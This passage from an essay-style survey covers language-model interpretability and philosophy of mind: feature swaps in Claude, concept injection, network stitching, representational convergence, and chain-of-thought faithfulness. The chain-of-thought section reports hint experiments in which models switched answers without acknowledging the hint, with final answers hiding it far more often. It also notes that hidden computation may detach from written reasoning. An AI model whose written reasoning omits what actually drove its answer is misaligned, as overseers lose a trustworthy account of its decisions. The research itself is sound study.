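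This meets Harding's criterion of use, but the prompt involves only one computation that uses the internal state for "Texas", the step that finds a state's capital. The result would be the same if no other computation used that internal state.

In the paper's multilingual experiments, the researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in each language, but they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength. The influential features also overlapped less across languages than the active ones did, with only 10 of the 27 appearing in the simplified reconstructions for all three.

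Another feature is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to academic journals. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to work out the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Very different texts can therefore produce the same state. But the state makes the result end in 5 in all these cases, so they don't show that different computations use it.

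The calculation "(4 + 5) * 3" is a better example of features with two uses. According to the reconstruction, the features for 4 + 5 make Claude more likely to say "9", and when the context shows that more steps follow, they also supply the 9 for the multiplication.

Claude's rhymes provide stronger evidence because the researchers tested them by intervention. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit", the planned last word, were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. Steering the model towards a different final word worked only at the line break, so the effect did not depend on copies of the plan at other positions. The researchers also inserted planned words into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line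 with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The examples show that a state can serve more than one computation in a language model, but they don't show how often this happens.

### One swap, many questions

The experiment that replaced "France" with "China" comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also reports a larger version. The researchers used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category, and applied the same swap whatever the question. The answer that fit the new item became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Number words gave the worst results and countries the best, so the France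 example is one of the more favourable cases. Swaps tended to fail when the state had contained little of the original item's direction.

The researchers also tested concepts that the model had to infer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. Swapping its internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither word was in the prompt. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

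In the country experiment, the researchers made the swap at every position in the prompt and across a band of layers, which corresponds to reversing both copies in the table. The result shows that several computations respond to the same pattern, but each may do so in a different place. If so, the computations share a format but not a single state, like Fodor's belief box and desire box.

Other experiments in the study do separate two parts of the model's internal state that carry the same content. The researchers recorded the model's full pattern for a concept and split it into the directions associated with words, which accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model, for example, to think of a sport and name it. Swapping the word-associated part for another sport's put that sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials,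 while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%.

For questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the figures were 61% for the small, word-related part and 28% for the larger remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the word-related part at its original value, the 28% fell to 6%. The remainder had evidently produced most of its effect by causing later layers to change the word-related part. So most of what a probe might read about a concept has little direct effect on these answers.

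Some other computations don't depend on the word-related part. Apart from the Spanish passage that Claude continued in Spanish, the clearest case is text with lines of a fixed width. The researchers changed the word-related part of the model's character count from the forties to the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model then answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the text, it broke the lines in the same place as before. The results were the same across eleven passages. This is like Network 4, with one carrier for answering questions about the length and another for using it to format text.

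The study's broader claim is that the word-related directions work like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a shared store that many brain processes can use. Removing the strongest of these directions throughout the middle layers cut accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero, but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. These states therefore seem to serve many of the model's computations, but far from all.

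The researchers chose each direction for its average effect on the words the model later produces, so, as they acknowledge, some effect on the model's reports is unsurprising. That choice doesn't explain why replacing a spider with an ant yields the right number of legs. Independent evidence is still limited. *J-Space*, an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but that can't confirm the figures for Claude.

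### Reporting an injected concept

Researchers can also look for a second computation that uses an internal state by asking the model about that state. In 2025 Jack Lindsey introduced concept injection, in which researchers add a concept's direction to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with an injected "poetry" direction reported a thought about "language itself, or perhaps poetry". It added that it might only be reacting to the suggestion that something had been injected.

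The workspace study tested whether injecting a concept simply makes the model more likely to mention it everywhere, which would make the model's report of the concept unremarkable. The test involved injecting concepts into the user's message and checking what the model said at each point in its reply. After an injection of "lightning", the model named lightning when it had to say what it had detected, and not earlier. The injected state affected the report without forcing the word into the rest of the answer.

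The researchers also identified the attention heads that best copy word-related directions from one position to another. With all heads working, the model reported the injected concept in 54% of trials. When they disabled the top 1% of these heads in the relevant layers, the rate fell to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The model's ability to report the concept therefore seems to depend on these heads copying the injected content to the position where the model answers.

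Models can name a concept more easily than they can detect that somebody injected it. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, including a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", even though they had injected nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another possibility, which Lederman and Mahowald investigated. The altered state may make the preceding text look improbable, and the model may react to that mismatch. It could then detect that something was wrong without having access to the concept.

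Rivera and Africa trained models to detect such changes. The models detected up to 95.5% of them and identified 71.2% of concepts that had not been in their training, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites these results as support for the view that models have introspective abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. But the extra training may have created the computation that reports the concept, in which case the results show little more than a successful weak probe would.

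This section concerns whether the model's self-report uses the same state as other computations, more than whether the model has real self-knowledge. The lightning experiment is good evidence that the report uses the injected direction. Together with the swaps, it suggests that such directions serve both self-reports and reasoning about the world.

### Interventions that create their own effect

All these experiments rely on the assumption that the network normally uses a direction if changing that direction changes the answer in the expected way. Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false.

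Suppose that one part of a network is in the state (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum prompt. No later step uses the first number, but one would output "Paris" if the second were 1. Because the second number is 0 for both prompts, this part plays no role in the network's actual answers, which come from elsewhere. Let v = (0.71, 0.71) be the direction halfway between the two axes. The Eiffel Tower state has a component of 0.71 along v, and the Colosseum state has −0.71. If a researcher changes the Colosseum state's component to 0.71, the state becomes (0, 1), and the network outputs "Paris".

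The direction v passes the test because it combines one number that differs between the prompts but has no effect with another that has an effect but never differs. Makelov and colleagues call the second a dormant pathway. They found such directions in language models, including in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect these directions to be common in MLPs, where many combinations of hidden units cancel out before they reach the residual stream. They consider interventions on the residual stream less prone to the problem. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024.

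In the example, a researcher could expose the illusion by copying the two numbers separately. Copying the first has no effect, and copying the second changes nothing because its value is the same in both prompts. But in real networks, the directions are not already separated like this.

The word-related swaps are less vulnerable than most, because they act on the residual stream and the researchers didn't search for directions that would make those particular swaps succeed. The synonym experiment is more vulnerable, since features at six times their normal strength may trigger computations that ordinary text never triggers.

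### When the mapping does the work

Researchers often test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, such as "find the state that contains the city, then look up its capital". They map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, use this mapping to change a variable inside the network, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change. They usually allow only linear mappings, which assign directions to variables.

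Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. Two of the assumptions are that every input leaves a different state at each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then create the match by itself, by recognising the input from the state, working out what the algorithm would answer after the change, and choosing a state that makes the network give that answer.

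Their experiments showed that mappings can learn to do this in practice. One task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". With a flexible mapping, untrained language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of tests. The mapping also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. In a different task, a small network with random weights reached over 80%.

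Linear mappings were a better test, because their success rose roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they had learned some of the task themselves. The flexible mappings failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the mappings' training data.

### A more informative test

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings where there is reason to think a network encodes the content linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity case by case. They also stress that a mapping should work on new inputs.

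A stricter test of whether one state serves several computations is to find a direction using one task, or general text, and then apply it unchanged to other tasks. A mapping that has itself learned the capitals of countries should not also produce the right currencies. The swap of "France" for "China" meets this stricter condition, because the researchers derived both directions from general text and used them for every question. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would be a further check, since it should fail there.

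A fixed linear direction can still have components in two copies of a state, as in Network 4. To rule that out, researchers would need to change the state in one place, hold possible copies elsewhere at their original values, and keep the change within the range that ordinary inputs produce. The "rabbit" experiment comes closest. The plan influenced two different choices, and pushing the model towards another ending worked only at the line break. But the state there has many dimensions, so it could still contain one copy of "rabbit" for choosing the rhyme and another for choosing the words that lead up to it.

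## Whether the same content can move between networks

If two networks represent France with different directions, that content is vehicle-detachable. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the general idea that the same kind of mental state could occur in very different physical systems. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) compares this to chess, which people can play on an ordinary board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. The rules of chess determine which coconut is a pawn, but neural networks have no such rules, so researchers need a criterion for when states in two networks have the same content.

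### Positions and distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content depends on its position among the network's other possible states. In a simplified example, each face has a position in a three-dimensional space, where one dimension might be nose width, and faces that people find similar lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this gives no way to compare two networks. If one has twenty hidden units and the other thirty, their states are points in different spaces. To match up the dimensions, Churchland would have to say when two dimensions mean the same thing, but sameness of meaning is what his proposal was supposed to explain.

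Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match as long as the distances between states do. They measured the distance between every pair of states in each network and correlated the two lists of distances. The table gives made-up states for three colour samples. Network 6 has three hidden units, and the other two have two each.

| | Network 5 | Network 6 | Network 7 |
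|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (9, 1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Distance from red to orange | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Distance from red to blue | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Distance from orange to blue | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The distances in Network 6 are exactly twice those in Network 5, so the correlation is 1, even though the networks have different numbers of units. The correlation between Networks 5 and 7 is −1, because red and orange are the closest pair in one and the furthest apart in the other. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or enlarging all of a network's states does not change the correlation.

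Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Different networks received the samples in different codes, as if they belonged to species with different sense organs. To compare two networks, they correlated the distances between hidden states in one with the corresponding distances in the other. Networks that used the same code had correlations above 0.87. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 with others that used the same code. The distances between hidden states were only weakly related to the distances between inputs, so the networks had not simply copied the structure of the code.

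The results for different codes are less impressive. Networks trained on three of the codes had correlations above 0.8 with one another, but those codes were already similar. The fourth code replaced measurements of the light from each sample with the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. In the second experiment, networks that received measurements and networks that received list numbers had a correlation of only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because they trained these networks for less time. Still, the weakest match was between the networks whose input codes differed most.

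Churchland welcomed the method as a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it compares brain states and not contents, because the dimensions of a neural space are units, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings would be properties such as hardness. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks that rocks are much more animate than turtles. The two hardly share a concept of rock, although their concepts match on every dimension they have in common. Other differences seem harmless, such as one person knowing how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara when another has never heard of Guadalajara. As with inferential roles, Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to say which differences matter.

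The rock example is only partly fair to Laakso and Cottrell, who compare distances in the whole space. A belief that rocks are animate would probably bring the state for rocks closer to the state for turtles and so lower the correlation, but only if the comparison included turtles. Also, all of their networks learned the same five labels, so the experiments don't show what happens when networks know different things. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, also argued that Churchland's supporters can't use these simulations to answer the objection about differing background knowledge.

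Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content would be enough, even if someone could measure it. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like one without, but an animal needs to respond to them very differently. This suggests that no fixed level of correlation would always be high enough, because how similar two states must be depends on what the process that uses them has to distinguish.

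### Joining two networks

Researchers can test this directly by giving one network's states to another network. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the method, now called stitching, in 2015. Researchers take the early layers of a sender, A, and the late layers of a receiver, B, and train a simple map T between them without changing either network's own weights. For an input x, the combined network computes

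B_late(T(A_early(x))).

If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, researchers usually call the two networks compatible at that point. They tend to use linear maps, which can undo a rotation or a change of scale but not much more. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects this test with the comparison of distances. It shows that a measure of how well two networks' similarity structures match can limit the combined network's error.

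Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be compatible without capturing similar information, though many researchers have taken compatibility to show that they do. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. One network had learned to classify the images by colour and another by shape. Joining the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the shape network produced a network that classified these images more accurately than the shape network did alone.

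The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and used only such patches to train and test the map. The receiver had learned from grey digits. The combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits. The researchers then replaced the sender with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and this worked too.

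The map between two networks can itself determine which of their states correspond. Suppose the sender's state is (1, 0) for a red patch and (0, 1) for a green one, while the receiver outputs "zero" for (2, 1) and "one" for (1, 3). A matrix with the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3) turns the red state into the receiver's "zero" state and the green state into its "one" state. Swapping the columns would turn red into "one" and green into "zero" just as reliably. In general, a linear map can send the centres of several clusters to any targets in any order, provided that no centre is a weighted sum of the others. This condition almost always holds for ten random clusters in a space of many dimensions.

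Smith and colleagues also cut a digit network in two and joined the halves with a map that made the network classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. This worked particularly well at the later layers. The map turned the sending half's state for 7 into the receiving half's state for 8, even though the receiving half already had a state for 7. The map only needed the sending half to represent the ten classes differently from one another, regardless of what the classes were.

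Stitching doesn't always succeed. When Smith and colleagues connected a network for photographs to one for birdsong, the combination scored 88% when joined just before the final classifier, above the birdsong network's own 78%, but only 15% when joined at the earliest point. The random clusters worked less well as the researchers made them less distinct, so they think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's states form clear clusters. In some experiments, they also departed from the usual method by training the map on a task the receiver had never learned. But the first colour experiment followed the usual method and is enough to show that networks can be compatible without using the same information.

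Even when two networks use the same information, a map between them may lose much of it. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a map can succeed without reproducing the ordinary variation in the receiver's states. For example, it might send every picture of a 7 to one typical state, whether or not the 7 has a crossbar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading results to stitching's failure to account for invariances, the changes in the input that make no difference to a network. Its modified test can distinguish networks that rely on different cues.

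Another safeguard would be to test the map on contents left out of its training. Smith and colleagues tested theirs on new examples, but only from the same classes. In the example above, suppose the sender also has the state (1, 1) for a yellow patch. Training on red and green has already fixed the map, so it sends this state to (3, 4). If the receiver's state for the matching class is also at (3, 4), the networks share some structure that the map didn't create. If the states were random clusters, the third one would match only by luck.

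### Convergence in large models

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which would explain why networks share such structure. Under this hypothesis, as networks grow, their representations become more similar and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks process text and others images. The evidence came mainly from comparing which inputs different networks treat as similar, without training a map between them. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) had introduced this kind of comparison to neuroscience in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, as a way to relate brain recordings to computational models. Huh and colleagues found that larger and more capable models matched one another better, and suggested that this happens because they all model the same reality.

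However, larger networks also offer more opportunities for accidental matches. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this, and Landau and Keren recount that many of the reported effects then disappeared. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the correction largely removed the growth in centered kernel alignment, which compares similarities across all the inputs. It did not remove the growth in neighbour overlap, which measures how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

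Neighbour overlap is a much weaker kind of agreement. Two networks may both place Lyon nearest to Paris, Cusco nearest to Lima and Hue nearest to Hanoi, but differ in whether they place the French pair closer to the Peruvian pair or the Vietnamese one. Shi and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is about a strong form of convergence, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap. Weak agreement could still be enough for some processes. One that only has to recognise French cities might be able to use a translated state, even if one that compares continents could not.

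In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues used the hypothesis to translate between different models' text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise passages. They trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without giving it any pairs of embeddings from the same text. They reported that the translations were close to the embeddings the second model itself produces, even for models with different architectures and training data.

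This is possible in principle because the distances between states can identify them. Someone who saw the states of Networks 5 and 6 without labels could match them, since red is the only state that isn't on the longest side of the triangle, and orange is the one closer to red. If all three distances were equal, they couldn't be used to tell the states apart. Random clusters in a space of many dimensions are nearly the same distance apart, so a method without pairs could only guess which cluster belonged with which class.

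Translation without pairs is better evidence of shared structure than ordinary stitching, because stitching uses labels to learn where to map each cluster. But the translator is a trained network, and it still needs testing on kinds of text that were not in its training data. The models also learned from human writing, so they might share only patterns in how people use words.

### Whether matching geometry is matching content

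A network's states can mirror the states of another network, and they can also mirror the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls this a structural correspondence, meaning that states can be paired with things so that relations between the states preserve relations between the things. He describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which language models' states for colour words partly mirrored how similar the colours look to people. Williams warns that such correspondences are too common to give states content by themselves. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not be representing asteroids.

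Like Mallory, Williams therefore requires later processing to respond to the relations between states. He also requires that the match between those relations and relations in the world explain why the system succeeds at its task. As evidence that language models can respond to such relations, he cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues. They took a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia", though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

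It is harder to show that a model succeeds because its states mirror the world and not because they mirror word statistics. The two can differ, since "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra". Williams suggests altering a model's states to match either the real capitals or the most frequent word pairs more closely, and checking which change improves its performance more. In a 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed models' states away from a city's real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the states matched word statistics.

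Williams agrees with Mollo and Millière that training on human judgements can give a model a task that concerns the world, so what counts as better performance depends on how the model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had noticed yet, "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer for a model trained only to predict text, but not for one also trained on human judgements to give true answers. The two models might have almost identical geometry, since one could be a slightly modified version of the other, yet on Williams's account their states could represent different things.

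Theories that tie content to consumers also allow the same geometry to have different contents. Fodor and Lepore describe a pattern of activity that makes an animal flee. If the same neurons were built into a larger brain, their new connections might stop the pattern from having that effect. On a view like Millikan's, it might then no longer mean danger. In the experiment with the shifted digits, the receiving half used the translated state for 7 just as it had previously used its state for 8.

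In Fodor's own theory, a state's content depends on what causes it. If French cities cause one state in one network and a quite different state in another, both in the right way, then both states can mean France, whatever their neighbouring states are. On this view, how closely the geometries of two networks match doesn't show whether the networks have any contents in common.

If content moves from one network to another, mistakes should move with it. Suppose the sender places Liège in France, while the receiver, using its own states, places it in Belgium. Researchers could train a map between the networks on other cities, then use it to pass the sender's state for Liège to the receiver. If the receiver's answers then placed Liège in France and gave Paris as the capital of Liège's country, the receiver would have taken over the sender's mistake and used it in more than one answer. A map that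 had only learned to produce correct answers should not cause this error. A poor map might still put Liège in the wrong country by accident, so researchers would need to test many such mistakes and check that the receiver repeats the sender's particular errors.

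## Whether written reasoning carries a model's thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought. A model asked for 24% of 30% may write "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072" and then answer "7.2%". That line may be part of the model's reasoning if the model needed it to reach the answer, but if the model would have given the same answer without it, the line may only be a report of a computation done elsewhere.

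This is Carruthers's question about whether speech constitutes thought or expresses it. He asked it about people, so applying it to language models is a reconstruction. Others have drawn looser parallels. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* compares written reasoning with people thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, proposes that a language model could do for a larger system what inner speech does for a person. He cites Carruthers for the idea that inner speech makes content available to many mental systems, but doesn't discuss whether a model's text constitutes its thinking.

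### Two routes to later steps

A result that a transformer computes at one position can reach later positions in two ways. Attention can copy it from the activations, but only into a higher layer. Later positions can therefore use the output of layer 10 only from layer 11 onwards, and they can't use the output of the last layer this way at all. The result can also be carried by the word the model writes, which becomes the next input and enters at the first layer, so every layer can work on it again. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) attributes the benefit of written reasoning partly to this loop from output to input, which makes the network effectively deeper.

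A sentence passes Carruthers's test only if no other state with the same content comes between it and its effects. If the test is taken literally, every written word fails, because it affects the network only through the activations computed from it. But Carruthers counted an imagined sentence and its interpretation as one state. It is more useful to ask whether later steps depend on the written word, or whether activations that already carried its content would have led to the same answer without it.

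### Cutting and corrupting the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. The model, which had 175 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets and wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. On three sets of science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Without any reasoning, the model correctly answered about 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it apparently relied on the text for problems it could not reliably solve without it.

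However, a model that can answer without the written reasoning may still use it when it is present. In another experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. In the altered reasoning, the second figure was 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, and chose a wrong answer, although the question still contained the correct figure.

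Changing a word in a transformer's text separates the two routes because it leaves the activations at all earlier words unchanged. Just before the altered number, the network's state presumably still favoured "24", but the later steps used the written "20", so the text seems to have carried the reasoning in this case.

Mistakes in the reasoning changed more answers than cuts to it did on all eight sets. On exam questions from 57 subjects, for example, mistakes changed an average of roughly 21% of answers, and cuts changed roughly 12%. One would expect this if the model often uses text it could do without. But the model also rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each mistake, which can change an answer by chance.

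Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the exact words matter little. The content seems to be detachable from its wording, at least to the extent that several sentences can express it.

Reliance on the written reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models also relied less on the text, and all models relied on it less for easier sums. The same sentence could therefore help determine a small model's answer but have no effect on a large one's. Lanham and colleagues add that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning. Even text that changes the answer may leave out other influences on it.

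### Influences that the text leaves out

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used hints to test for such omissions. In this test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes these results and repeats the test on 12 other models, including another version of one that Chen and colleagues used.

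Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests it was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed. One method of judging the responses gave an overall rate of 69.7%, and another gave 82.6%. The rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the responses.

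Reasoning that omits a hint is an incomplete report of why the model chose its answer, but it could still be part of how the model chose it. Someone might silently say "I must use less fuel" because of a poster they saw that morning, then walk because of those words, even though the words don't mention the poster. Similarly, a hint could influence which considerations a model writes down, and these could then determine the answer. Or the hint could determine the answer through the activations alone, with the text only providing a justification, much as the patient who said he was going to get a Coke may have made up his reason. Checking whether the text mentions the hint can't distinguish these cases.

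*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a test that goes further. The researchers take cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, keep the hint in the question, and replace all the reasoning with three dots. They count the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the hint was enough without the reasoning. This is closer to Carruthers's test because it measures the text's effect on the answer, though a model may again have used text it didn't need.

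Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A word such as "professor" doesn't prove that the model relied on the professor's opinion, but the gap is large, so a final answer can be a much poorer account of the model's reasoning than the reasoning text.

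### Reasoning over dots

If written reasoning helps only because it gives the network more positions at which to compute, meaningless text might help too. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this with a transformer of 34 million weights. The network received a list of groups of digits and had to decide whether any three groups, added position by position, gave only sums ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of twelve groups, networks that first processed a row of dots were right 100% of the time, compared with 66%, which was close to chance, for networks that had to answer immediately.

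The researchers describe how this could work. In one layer, each dot's position can add a different pair of groups, and in the next layer it can look for a third group that brings the total to zero. The position that gives the answer then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

The networks learned this only when their training also included written solutions that broke the problem into independent sums. With dots alone, they got about 71% right on slightly longer lists, no better than without dots. Training on solutions in which each step depended on the one before didn't help either. Unlike a written word, a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it returns no result to the first layer. Dots therefore allow more work in parallel but not a longer chain of steps, and Pfau and colleagues don't expect them to help a transformer with problems such as deciding whether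 two points in a large graph are connected.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" warns that a model's hidden computations could become "increasingly detached" from its written reasoning, meaning that the text no longer reflects the computation. This is different from use-detachability, because the activations at the filler dots might still have only one consumer.

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that dots didn't help their model. Some larger models now benefit without special training, as *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found with the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler such as dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because attention only covers earlier text, so those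 positions have no access to the question.

The researchers then looked for intermediate results at the dots by applying the matrix that normally produces next-token scores to activations in earlier layers. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. As in the Texas experiment, the model seems to have found an intermediate result without writing it down.

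To test whether the model used these activations, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied what the model had stored for attention at the dots from its run on the first question into its run on the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th place among the possible answers to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In a similar test with equations, 35% of the answers changed, but only 6% changed to the other question's answer. Complete swaps may have been rare because the model could still attend to the second question.

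The dots are the same for every question, so they can't be a sentence about Mozart's age. If the model can be said to think of his age, the words don't carry that thought. The thought would still have a vehicle, because the activations carry its content, and moving them to another run sometimes moves the content too. Fodor and Carruthers both allow thoughts with unspoken vehicles. The experiment doesn't show whether the activations have the sentence-like parts that Fodor's theory requires.

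### Reasoning in vectors

Hao and colleagues developed Coconut, a method that feeds the network's final vector h back in as the next input without first converting it to a word. The vector enters at the first layer, as a word would, so the method allows a longer chain of steps.

Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, in stages. It first learned to solve problems with written reasoning. The researchers then replaced the first written step with one or more vectors, then the first two steps, and so on. Each problem consisted of statements linking concepts, and the model had to find a chain of up to six links between them. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often invented links or followed a chain to the wrong place. Its accuracy improved as it used more vectors.

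One explanation is that a vector can keep several options open. Suppose the directions for two possible next steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final vector is (0.6, 0.4). A model that writes words has to choose one step, and only that step becomes the next input. Coconut feeds back (0.6, 0.4), which contains both. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through, its choices of next step suggested that its vectors had represented several options. They report that theoretical work by Zhu and colleagues in 2025 showed this can make vectors more efficient than words for certain tasks.

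The behaviour after the switch is only indirect evidence, though, because a state that merely represents uncertainty about the next step could also make several words likely. To show that the model was following both options, researchers would have to remove one from the vector and check that later steps lost only that option.

A vector also does not necessarily carry the same content as the sentence it replaces. Hao and colleagues trained the vectors to help with the rest of the solution, not to preserve the missing sentence. CODI, introduced by Shen and colleagues in 2025, comes closer to translation because it trains a network that reasons in vectors to match, at certain steps, the internal states of one that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies cause and effect among the steps of both methods in models with up to 4 billion weights. If a vector could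 replace a written step and have the same effects on all the steps that depend on it, that would be good evidence that the step's content is vehicle-detachable.

The table compares the three kinds of reasoning.

| Reasoning in | Next input | Can a result return to the first layer? | Possible consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The word the model chose | Yes, if the word conveys it | The same network, other networks and people |
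| Dots | Another dot | No | Later positions in the same network |
| Vectors | The whole final vector | Yes | The same network, or another with a suitable map |

All three kinds of reasoning use a vehicle. Words are the most detachable from any particular use, since any system that can process the language can use them. Buckner describes a robot system from Google in which separate programs describe the scene, plan the next action and check whether it succeeded, each adding sentences to a shared text. When a person asks the robot to put every block in a bowl of a different colour, the planner relies on the sentences that describe where the blocks are. The text is clearly part of the system's reasoning, because the programs communicate through it. This resembles Carruthers's proposal that sentences combine thoughts from different modules, but engineers built the robot that way, so it is not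 evidence that human minds work like this.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

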